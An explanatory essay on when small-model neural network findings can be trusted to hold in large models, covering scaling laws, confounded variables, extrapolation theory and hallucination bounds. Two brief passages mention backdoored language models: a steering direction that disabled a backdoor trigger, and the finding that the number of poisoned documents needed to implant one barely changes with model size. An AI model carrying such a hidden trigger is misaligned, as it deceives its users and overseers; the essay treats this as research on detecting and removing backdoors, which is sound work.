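# Scale-independent mechanisms as grounds for trusting small-model results

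## The argument and the quantities that make up scale

Many experiments on neural networks use small networks because large ones cost too much to train more than once or twice. A researcher who discovers something in a small network then needs a reason to think it holds in a large one. One common reason is a scale-independent mechanism, which is a causal explanation in which no step depends on the model's parameter count. The parameter count, usually written N, is the number of adjustable values (or weights) that training sets. If no step in the explanation depends on N, a larger network should behave the same way.

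*Position* (2025), a paper urging AI companies to release small versions of their largest models, makes the argument explicitly for interventions on a model's internal activity. Researchers look for a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept, then push the activity along it to change what the model writes. The paper predicts that an intervention found in a model with 1 billion parameters will still steer the same concepts at 70 billion, or even 700 billion, because it acts on directions that stay stable as models grow.

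That reason does not involve parameter count, but the surrounding passage does. According to that passage, small networks store many more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap (superposition), while larger networks gradually give each feature its own direction. If that is right, pushing along one direction in a small model probably disturbs several features at once, while in a large model it may disturb only one. The intervention might still transfer, but its side effects at 1 billion parameters would be a poor guide to those at 70 billion. This is a hidden scale dependence, meaning a dependence on model size, data, training length or depth that enters through an unstated assumption or an uncontrolled variable.

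### The argument in premises

Call the finding F and the mechanism M. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. F holds in small models.
2. M produces F in those models.
3. No step of M depends on N.
4. M also operates in the large model, and nothing there overrides it.
5. So F holds in the large model.

The absence of N from a mechanism, which people who use the argument tend to emphasize, does little on its own to show that a small-model result will hold in a large model. The mechanism may be the wrong explanation of the small-model result, or it may be present in the large model but outweighed by a stronger effect.

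Different kinds of explanation support different premises. A data statistic is a property of the training set, such as the number of facts that occur in it only once, and can be computed without training a model. It is fixed before the model exists, so its independence from N is about as secure as it could be. It is also the same for a large model trained on the same text. This does not show that the statistic produces F, or that a larger model uses the text in the same way.

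An explanation from optimization is based on the procedure that adjusts the weights. It mainly helps show that M operates in the large model, since much the same procedure trains both the small and large models. It gives weaker support to the claim that N plays no role, because researchers normally change some of the procedure's settings as models grow.

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If F disappears when researchers disable those components (an ablation), that is good evidence that M produces F. Researchers can often describe the computation without mentioning size, but they can establish that the large model contains the circuit and relies on it only by examining that model's internals.

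A more general reason for optimism comes from *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, in which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a belief many theorists share, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous surface. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They also cite evidence that networks of different widths and designs arrive at similar internal representations, but grant that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), by contrast, reads earlier work on models of 1 to 30 million parameters as a sign that small models differ in kind from large ones. The two views can be reconciled, because a sequence of networks can approach a limit while its smallest members remain far from it. The hypothesis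 doesn't establish how close a 10-million-parameter model is to that limit.

### What happens in training

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that came next, and calculates the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.5 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 12.

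The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update is called a training step. The learning rate controls how far the weights move in a step, and the batch size is the number of tokens used in a step. Both are hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose. The number of training tokens, D, is the batch size times the number of steps, so repeated text counts each time it is used.

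Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for each token and passes an updated list to the next layer. Width is the length of that list, and depth is the number of layers. Parameter count grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. For instance, DeepMind's Chinchilla has the same depth as its predecessor Gopher (80 layers) but half the width (8,192 against 16,384), so it has a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion).

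A trained model can also take on a new task without further training steps. If a prompt lists a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French, even though its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning, and several well-known claims about mechanisms concern it.

### The loss law and compute-optimal training

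Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that a short formula describes the loss at the end of training:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L0 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable. The term A/N^a is the loss added by finite model size, because even the best possible transformer with N parameters predicts less well than the perfect predictor. The term B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, because training stops after D tokens, before the weights reach the best values for that size.

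The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting algorithm had stopped too early. The corrected values are L0 = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size and data terms are about 0.36 each, and the total loss is about 2.53.

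If this model trained forever on fresh text, the data term would shrink to zero but the size term would remain, so the loss would never fall below 2.17. A model of 10 billion parameters reaches 2.13 with 200 billion tokens. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a small model cannot learn some part of the training distribution, however much data it gets. They concede that power laws need not hold that far out, so the argument motivates this conclusion more than it proves it. Still, under this law the loss always depends on N, as does anything that appears only once the loss falls below a certain level, so neither can be called scale-independent.

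The formula assumes that its data term does not depend on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues left N out of that term because they expected it to follow the convergence rate of gradient methods, which in theory does not depend on the number of dimensions. More recently, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found that adding the size and data terms left an error about three times larger than a form in which the terms interact and the bigger one dominates. Their models were all below 1 billion parameters, but the result gives some reason to doubt that size and data can be treated as separate influences.

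A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, then, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, and one particular split gives the lowest loss. Training at that split is compute-optimal. There, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20.2 billion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model 205 billion, and a 1-trillion-parameter model 21.2 trillion. The ratio D/N, or tokens per parameter, hardly moves from 20. (An earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues had recommended growing models much faster than data, a disagreement with causes of its own.)

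Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, and whether the best ratio stays constant is disputed. *Skaling* (2026) reports that it declines as budgets grow. At 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond the available data, the additive formula fitted to a newer set of runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the paper's own law gives 20 to 40.

Companies mostly ignore the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. A small model is cheap to run, so it is worth training far longer than a fixed training budget alone would justify. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Among 257 models that Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues checked, the median for ordinary (dense) models is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and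 100 billion. A comparison of published models by size is therefore also a comparison by tokens per parameter, with the smaller models trained on more.

### What else grows when N grows

Researchers often say "scale" when they mean the number of parameters, N, but in a typical series of models almost everything else changes along with N. One example is Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models trained at about 20 tokens per parameter (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023, *Cerebras-GPT*). The step counts below are tokens divided by batch size.

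| Parameters | Tokens | Width | Layers | Batch size (tokens) | Steps (approx.) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 2.2B | 768 | 10 | 246K | 9,000 | 0.0006 |
| 1.3B | 26.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 1.08M | 24,000 | 0.0002 |
| 2.7B | 53.0B | 2,560 | 32 | 1.08M | 49,000 | 0.0002 |
| 6.7B | 133.2B | 4,096 | 32 | 2.13M | 63,000 | 0.00012 |
| 13B | 257.1B | 5,120 | 40 | 1.47M, then 2.21M | 135,000 | 0.00012 |

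A behavior that takes 55,000 training steps to appear, whatever the model's size, would be absent in this series up to 2.7 billion parameters and present from 6.7 billion. Plotted against parameter count (N), it would look just like a capability that emerges with size, even though N had no effect on it. The opposite error is just as easy to make. A researcher could correctly show that N is irrelevant, predict that a small-model result will carry over, and be wrong because the large model trained for fifteen times as many steps.

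One remedy is to hold D fixed, as in the Pythia series, another open family, where every model was trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens. But tokens per parameter (D/N) then fall as N rises, from about 107 at 2.8 billion parameters to 25 at 12 billion. No series can vary N and keep both D and D/N constant, so a researcher has to decide which of the two the mechanism is expected to depend on.

Width and depth can also affect a mechanism differently. Pythia's 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and differ in architecture only in width. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compared how they process filler-gap dependencies, the link between a word like "what" and the empty place later in the sentence where it belongs. The two models behaved alike, while models with more layers did the same work in earlier layers.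 Extra width therefore seems to have left this mechanism unchanged, while extra depth seems to have moved it. This is only one pair of models and one piece of grammar, but saying that "the mechanism does not depend on size" would hide the difference between width and depth.

In one dispute over transformer design, depth mattered more than parameter count. Transformers contain normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside a layer within a reasonable range. Designers can place these steps before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the question of which was better stayed open for nearly three years, until a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. That explanation does not depend on a particular parameter count, but the advantage is greatest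 in deep models, so a researcher who compared only shallow ones could easily have missed it.

Training length can also hide a dependence when the same mechanism forms by different routes. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained a model of 0.53 million parameters and one of 85.9 million to tell apart sequences of the form ABA and ABB. Both developed a mechanism that represents the abstract pattern. The larger model first relied on statistics of the particular symbols, but the smaller one skipped that phase, apparently because it lacked the capacity for it. Someone who stopped training the larger model early would have concluded that the mechanism was missing.

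### How far the inference has to reach

Small research models and modern systems differ greatly in scale. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do the training, for days at a time. Only 17% reported training language models of under 1 billion parameters from scratch. In recent studies, Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 268 million parameters, and Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues used models of 60 to 778 million. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, whose team included people at AI companies, went up to 4 billion. Interpretability researchers first described circuits and induction heads, a much-studied component of in-context learning, in models of 1 to 10 million parameters. Simon and colleagues describe modern systems as having hundreds of billions of parameters and training on trillions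 of tokens.

Going from 1 billion parameters to 200 billion multiplies N by 200 and, if tokens grow in proportion, multiplies the computation by 40,000. The same arithmetic explains the appeal of small models. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

The first premise is still uncertain even though small runs take little compute, because small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters than larger ones. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% came within a small margin of the best result at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. With only 16 settings per size, they could not reliably recover the loss law, and they needed 256 to recover it accurately. A small-model finding may therefore be an accident of poor tuning, which is a separate problem from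 whether it transfers.

The obvious alternative to arguing from a mechanism is to fit a curve to the small models' losses and extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues tried this with pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm did better over that range, but the prediction for larger models depended on L0. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when each design had its own fitted L0, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the two shared a value. L0 is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. The curves therefore could not settle which design wins at large scale, which made an explanation of why one design trains better more valuable.

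## How a claim of size independence can be tested

Toxicologists and economists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A toxicologist wants to know what a chemical does to people but can only test it on rats. An economist has results from a pilot program in one city and has to judge whether the program would work in another. Philosophers of science call this the problem of extrapolation: how to extend a causal claim from a system researchers can experiment on to one they mostly can't, when the two probably differ in ways that matter.

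### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel devoted a book, *Across the Boundaries* (2008), to the problem. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes the simplest policy, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Its weakness is that the less researchers know about two systems, the more freely they may extrapolate, because they can name fewer differences. Arguing that a finding must hold in large networks because nobody has thought of a way for size to matter has the same weakness.

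A stricter policy would require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both systems, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works to show that it shares the mechanism, and if they had that knowledge, they wouldn't need the other system. For example, a company that can train a large model several times, with and without the proposed cause, has no use for the small-model result. University groups usually need that result because they are unable to do those training runs, but without the runs they seem to have no way to justify relying on it.

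Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the stages of the causal process in the system they can study, then compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion. His main example is aflatoxins, which experiments found to cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but a controlled trial would be unethical, so toxicologists compared how the three species metabolize the toxins. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the compounds very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The toxins also produced the same kind of mutation in live rats and in human cells in a dish. Toxicologists could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process from exposure to tumor in a person.

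Late stages are especially informative because, if any earlier difference would have to show up at a later stage, comparing the later stage also covers the earlier ones. That is a strong assumption, though. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that several mechanisms can produce the same distribution of outcomes, so agreement in what researchers observe doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. The theorem at the center of Steel's account also supports only a conclusion about direction, that the cause promotes the effect in the target, whereas people who cite small-model results usually want to know how large the effect will be.

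This circularity is less of a problem for neural networks than for people. Training a large model is expensive, but inspecting an already trained one is fairly cheap. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every internal activation. A group that could never train a 70-billion-parameter model can still check one stage of a mechanism inside one if its weights are public.

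### Marking where two systems may differ

Steel's method depends on knowing where to look for differences. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal way to record where two populations might differ. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute its value in a target population from experiments done elsewhere plus observations of the target. The researcher first draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then adds a node pointing to each variable that might be set by a different process in the two populations. Leaving the node out means assuming that the process is the same in both. Algebraic rules then determine whether the assumptions in the diagram are enough to compute the effect.

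In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and the question is what it would do in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, the answer is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is age, do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment, and the star marks New York. The formula weights the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. If 20% of people are older in Los Angeles and 40% in New York, the treatment helps 14% of people in Los Angeles and 18% in New York.

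Suppose that nobody recorded age, and that z is language skill, which rises with age but has no effect on the treatment. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if skill differs between the cities because their residents' ages differ, but it applies to New York unchanged if skill differs because New Yorkers learn languages younger. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing what causes the difference.

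Models are often matched by parameter count, but models of the same size can differ greatly in how long they were trained. At about 1.3 billion parameters, for example, a Pythia model trained on 11 times as many tokens as its Cerebras-GPT counterpart. If a behavior depends on training length, comparing models of equal size mixes networks with very different amounts of training, much as comparing people of equal language skill mixes different ages.

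The formula also reweights only measured effects. If the variable that matters is tokens per parameter, and the large model's value lies outside the range of the small experiments, those experiments provide no effect to reweight. A skeptic who adds a node to every variable has assumed that the two populations share no mechanism, so no experimental result transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." A claim of size independence is easier to check if its author lists the variables that were given no node.

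### Scale models and the Reynolds number

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed theory of when a small model is a good guide to a large object. The most important quantity is the Reynolds number:

Re = ρVL/μ

In this formula ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L a length such as the width of the wing, and μ the viscosity. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial forces to viscous ones, as NASA's *Similarity Parameters* explains. If a wind-tunnel test and a flight have the same Reynolds number, this ratio is the same in both, whatever the sizes of the model and the aircraft. The National Academies' *Appendix D* gives the example of a quarter-scale model, for which engineers must raise the pressure and lower the temperature by a combined factor of four to make up for the shorter length.

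Speeding up the air would also raise the Reynolds number, but it would change the Mach number (the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound) and so distort the effects of compression. According to the National Academies, matching the two numbers in separate tests works much less well than matching both at once.

In flight, the shock wave on the wing of the C-141, a large transport aircraft, sat up to 20% of the wing's width farther back than wind-tunnel tests had indicated, which greatly changed the forces on the wing. Cahill and Connor (1979), in *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation*, report that later tests over the missing range of Reynolds numbers showed that the discrepancy was due entirely to the Reynolds number. Extending the curves from low Reynolds numbers would not have predicted the flight result. Cahill and Connor made more progress by studying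 an intermediate step, the way the airflow detaches near the rear edge of the wing. When plotted against the right combination of pressure and Mach number, the curves for that step kept their shape and only shifted as the Reynolds number changed.

Neural networks may have ratios similar to the Reynolds number. Simon and colleagues describe theories in which data and parameters both grow without limit and the network's behavior depends on the ratio between them. But aerodynamicists can use the equations of motion to derive both the Reynolds number and the other quantities they have to match. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for a transformer, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

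### Six tests

1. Look for size in the derivation's assumptions. N can drop out of a final formula and still be present in the conditions for using it, in phrases such as "a sufficiently wide network" or "trained to convergence". Simon and colleagues note that an infinitely large network with a fixed dataset can fit its training data perfectly, and that this limit therefore fails to capture how loss falls with size. A result derived in that limit contains no N, but it assumes that N is enormous relative to the data.

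2. Vary N, D, training duration and depth separately. For N and D, the smallest useful design has four runs, with each quantity at a low and a high value in every combination. Separating duration in steps from D also means changing the batch size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads (components that draw information from other tokens) that focus on the immediately preceding token. In Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, they emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Because all these models process the same number of tokens per step, the result can't show whether steps or tokens set the timing.

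3. Manipulate the proposed cause at several sizes. An ablation or a change to the training data in one model tests the mechanism only there. Repeating the experiment at other sizes, with the same range of doses, shows whether the response changes. If it weakens steadily as N grows, the mechanism depends on size even if the finding appears in every model tested.

4. Measure the intermediate step as well as the outcome. An outcome can stay the same while a different mechanism takes over, and an intermediate step can start to change before the outcome does. In Trott's experiment, every size developed previous-token heads, but in larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. It would be right to say that the heads form at all these sizes, and wrong to say that they form equally strongly. Timing was also more consistent than position, so anyone who claims that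 two networks share "the same" circuit should specify in what respect.

5. Predict a larger held-out size in advance. Researchers should write down a number and a margin of error before they see the larger model's result. If they predict no change, they should also state the smallest change their experiment could detect, because a noisy enough measurement will find no change in almost anything. A successful prediction supports the mechanism only if a simple curve through the small-model results would have predicted something else.

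6. Check that tuning and metrics are equally fair at each size. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters, so a single set of settings can create a trend by itself, a suspicion that also arises over the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. Metrics can do the same. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common scores for the similarity of two networks' representations have a chance level that depends on width. Searching across layers for a good match inflates the scores further in deeper networks, which offer more layers to choose from.

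### An effect that cancels along the usual path

The second test matters most when researchers follow the standard practice of increasing training data in proportion to model size. Suppose an effect is proportional to N^0.3 × D^-0.3, so it gets stronger with more parameters (N) and weaker with more data (D). In a compute-optimal series, D = 20N, so the effect is proportional to N^0.3 × (20N)^-0.3, which is 20^-0.3, or about 0.41, at every size. A plot of the effect against parameter count would be flat.

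Training a model of fixed size on 16 times more data reduces the effect to 16^-0.3, or about 44%, of its earlier strength. At the roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter that Meta used for Llama 3 8B, the effect would be about a quarter of its compute-optimal value. Concluding from the flat plot that scale doesn't matter would therefore be badly wrong for the models people use.

Adding more sizes to the series doesn't help. N and D rise together along it, so the data reveal only the sum of the two exponents, which is zero here whether they are 0.3 and -0.3 or both zero. Two runs away from the usual path are enough to tell these apart:

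| | 20 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 4 billion parameters | 1.52 | 1.00 |

An inexact cancellation can also mislead. With exponents of 0.30 and -0.28, the effect would grow by only about 5% over a tenfold range of compute-optimal sizes, too little for most experiments to detect.

A finding like this can still transfer. The effect depends only on N/D, which plays the same role as the Reynolds number, so results from a small model hold for any large model with the same ratio. But it would be wrong to say that the effect doesn't depend on scale. Any flat result is worth checking for a dependence on N/D, including the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off) barely changes with model size.

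### The case for optimism

*Position* is much more confident. It proposes that companies release "analog" models with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters of their largest systems, and it claims that safety interventions found in the small models reliably transfer to the large ones. In one experiment it cites, researchers found a direction in the internal activity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that switched off a backdoor. They used a small learned network to translate the direction to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the backdoor's trigger rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, directions from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters reproduced the full dose-response curves of an 8-billion-parameter model.

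These experiments manipulate the proposed cause at more than one size, which is better evidence than a similarity score. But the largest difference in size is a factor of eight, while an analog model would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its target. Translating a direction also requires access to the large model's internals. Outsiders would not have that access under this proposal, so the company would have to do the translation itself.

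One of the paper's two reasons to expect transfer is that performance improves smoothly with scale. Smooth change is easier to forecast, but it can still be large, as it was for the C-141's shock position.

The other reason is the conjecture, known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations converge as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that most of the reported convergence in overall geometry disappeared after correcting for width and depth. Local agreement remained, in that different models still tend to agree on which items are close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

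The original hypothesis predicts that large models resemble one another more than small ones do. Even if it is right, then, it gives more support for carrying a result from one large model to another than from a small model to a large one. Trott's results fit this prediction, since the development of previous-token heads was more similar between two models when both were larger.

Analog models have an advantage over ordinary small models because they would share the large model's data and training objective and then learn to imitate its outputs, which removes several possible differences. They would still differ from the large model in tokens per parameter. If the analog saw all of the same text, its ratio would be 20 to 200 times higher, and the effect in the cancellation example would be only 20% to 41% as strong as in the large model.

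Simon and colleagues are optimistic for broader reasons. They argue that a scientific theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is already taking shape, partly because very different networks often behave alike. For instance, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They write that a precise account of such similarities would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model applies to many others.

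Simon and colleagues also warn that the theory will probably break down "in many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". This is a serious limitation for someone who can afford only small models, because a pattern found in a small network may fall outside the theory's range. It would help if the theory specified where it starts to break down, and they do want it to be explicit about its limits.

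### A finding without an established mechanism

Research on "impossible languages" shows how hard it is to judge whether a small-model finding will hold in larger models when nobody has established why it occurs. Linguists construct these languages by altering English with rules that no human language uses, such as moving every second word to the end of the sentence. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that language models would learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model with just over 100 million parameters, learned ordinary English more efficiently. That seemed to count against Chomsky, but the result came without a tested explanation of why the other languages were harder, so no one could tell whether size, data or something else would change it.

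Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that larger models master most of these languages. They calculated how much higher perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was for each impossible language than for ordinary English. Some of their results are below. The fixed shuffle always rearranges sentences of a given length in the same way, while the random shuffle has no rule to learn.

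| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Even-odd order | Fixed shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | a few billion | 30.3% | 58.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 9 trillion | 17.0% | 39.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 9 trillion | 15.0% | 36.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 18 trillion | 13.3% | 21.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 18 trillion | 10.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% |

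For languages that reverse part of a sentence or displace a verb marker, the gap at 14 billion parameters is below 3%, so generalizing from GPT-2 to all language models would have been wrong. The title's explanation is scaling, but model size and training data increased together. Between GPT-2 and the smallest Llama, parameters grew about ninefold and pretraining tokens grew by a factor of thousands. Within the Qwen family, where every model trained on the same number of tokens, 28 times more parameters reduced the even-odd gap only from 13.3% to 10.1%. The smallest Qwen also has a smaller gap than either Llama, despite having fewer parameters. The families differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that much of the improvement comes from data. A model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned the vocabulary and many of the facts, and mainly has to learn the rearrangement.

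The choice of metric also matters. When the results are converted from perplexity to loss, the even-odd rule adds about 8% to GPT-2's loss on ordinary English, 13% to the smallest Qwen's and 11% to the largest Qwen's. By that measure, the gap between GPT-2 and the newer models has not shrunk. It isn't obvious which measure is fairer, especially as the model families tokenize text differently.

Jia and colleagues propose a mechanism in which larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. Part of their evidence is that disabling individual layers raises perplexity less in larger models. However, the same increase in loss raises a perplexity of 23 (roughly GPT-2's) by about nine times as much as a perplexity of 2.5 (roughly the largest Qwen's), so much of this difference could come from measuring the effect in perplexity rather than loss. A better test would be to train models of several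 sizes from scratch on each language, first with the same number of tokens and then with the same number of tokens per parameter.

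## Facts seen once in training and the rate of hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday or a citation to an article that doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that occur only once in its training data. The proof doesn't depend on the model's parameter count or on its being a neural network. Unlike in the research on impossible languages, researchers described the mechanism here before they took measurements.

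### Counting what the training data missed

The result covers only arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that never saw the birthday in training can only guess it, however large the model is. The result doesn't cover questions like whether 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and get unseen cases right.

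Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common such unseen facts are, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. When someone draws n statements at random from a large source, the probability that the next statement will be new is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of statements that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. This works because if any statement is taken out of the sample and treated as the next draw, it is new only if it had occurred once. The error is roughly 1/√n, whatever the source looks like.

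Imagine a training set with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all of them true:

| Group | People | Mentions of each | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Local politicians | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Private individuals | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The singleton rate, or the share of statements that occur once, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should be about people missing from the training set. This estimate doesn't use the share of people mentioned once, which is much higher, at 62.5%.

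### From missing facts to false statements

The proof also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if, for every group of statements that it generates with equal probability, that probability equals the average probability of those statements in real text. The model's probability for each individual statement can still be wrong.

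The argument then has four steps:

1. The training data consists of n documents drawn at random, each with at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods.
2. The true statements missing from it have a total probability close to the singleton rate.
3. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability. If it gave them all zero, the zero group would contain true statements that do occur in real text, so the group's average would be above zero.
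4. The model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous. Nearly all of the probability in step 3 therefore goes to falsehoods.

In the example, 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements would be about people it has no information about. Each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements would be false.

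With at least 99% probability, the simplest form of the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for every statement to match its group's average. Step 4 assumes regularity, which means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Real facts are often partly predictable, and the more predictable they are, the less the bound applies.

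### A version with questions and "I don't know"

This form of the bound is not useful for birthdays because, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, the third term alone is 0.82. The bound also covers only models that write without a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) removed both limitations by comparing generation with classification. They use the model to classify a set of statements, half of them true and half random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They proved that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration.

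Suppose 20% of real text consists of true statements that never appeared in training and look just like false ones. In an equal mixture of true and false statements, a classifier that rejects all of these unseen truths is wrong about 20% of the true half, or 10% of the mixture. Doubling that error rate gives 20% again.

In this version, the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with a real answer, ignoring answers of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability:

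error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, is a weaker measure of miscalibration that compares how often real text and the model's own output exceed the threshold. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that is calibrated and has an error rate no higher than the singleton rate plus 13/√n, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

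The bound is informative only with a lot of data. With 1,000 birthday statements, the term containing n is about 2.4, so the lower bound on the error rate is negative. If the singleton rate stays at 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound is 7.7% for 1 million statements and 18% for 100 million.

### Where scale comes back

Larger models usually train on more text, and the singleton rate can change as text is added. If a million facts were equally likely to appear, the singleton rate would fall from 37% after 1 million statements to 2% after 4 million. Kalai and Vempala expect singletons to persist, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once even as datasets grow. But that is a fraction of distinct facts, and the bound uses singletons as a share of all statements. If 100 times more text contains 10 times more distinct facts, and half of the distinct facts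 occur once in both cases, the singleton rate falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The floor on hallucination can therefore depend on the amount of training text, D, even though it doesn't depend on model size, N.

Calibration is an assumption about trained models, so it could also make the result depend on model size. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces calibration. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some constant would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment. This only requires a model flexible enough to make it, which is a mild requirement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters by sampling 50 answers to each question and comparing the frequency of the most common answer with how often it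 was right. Base models, which have only had the initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Size made no significant difference, and even models below 1 billion parameters did well. This is good evidence for the assumption, although calibration on trivia and math questions is not quite the property used in either theorem.

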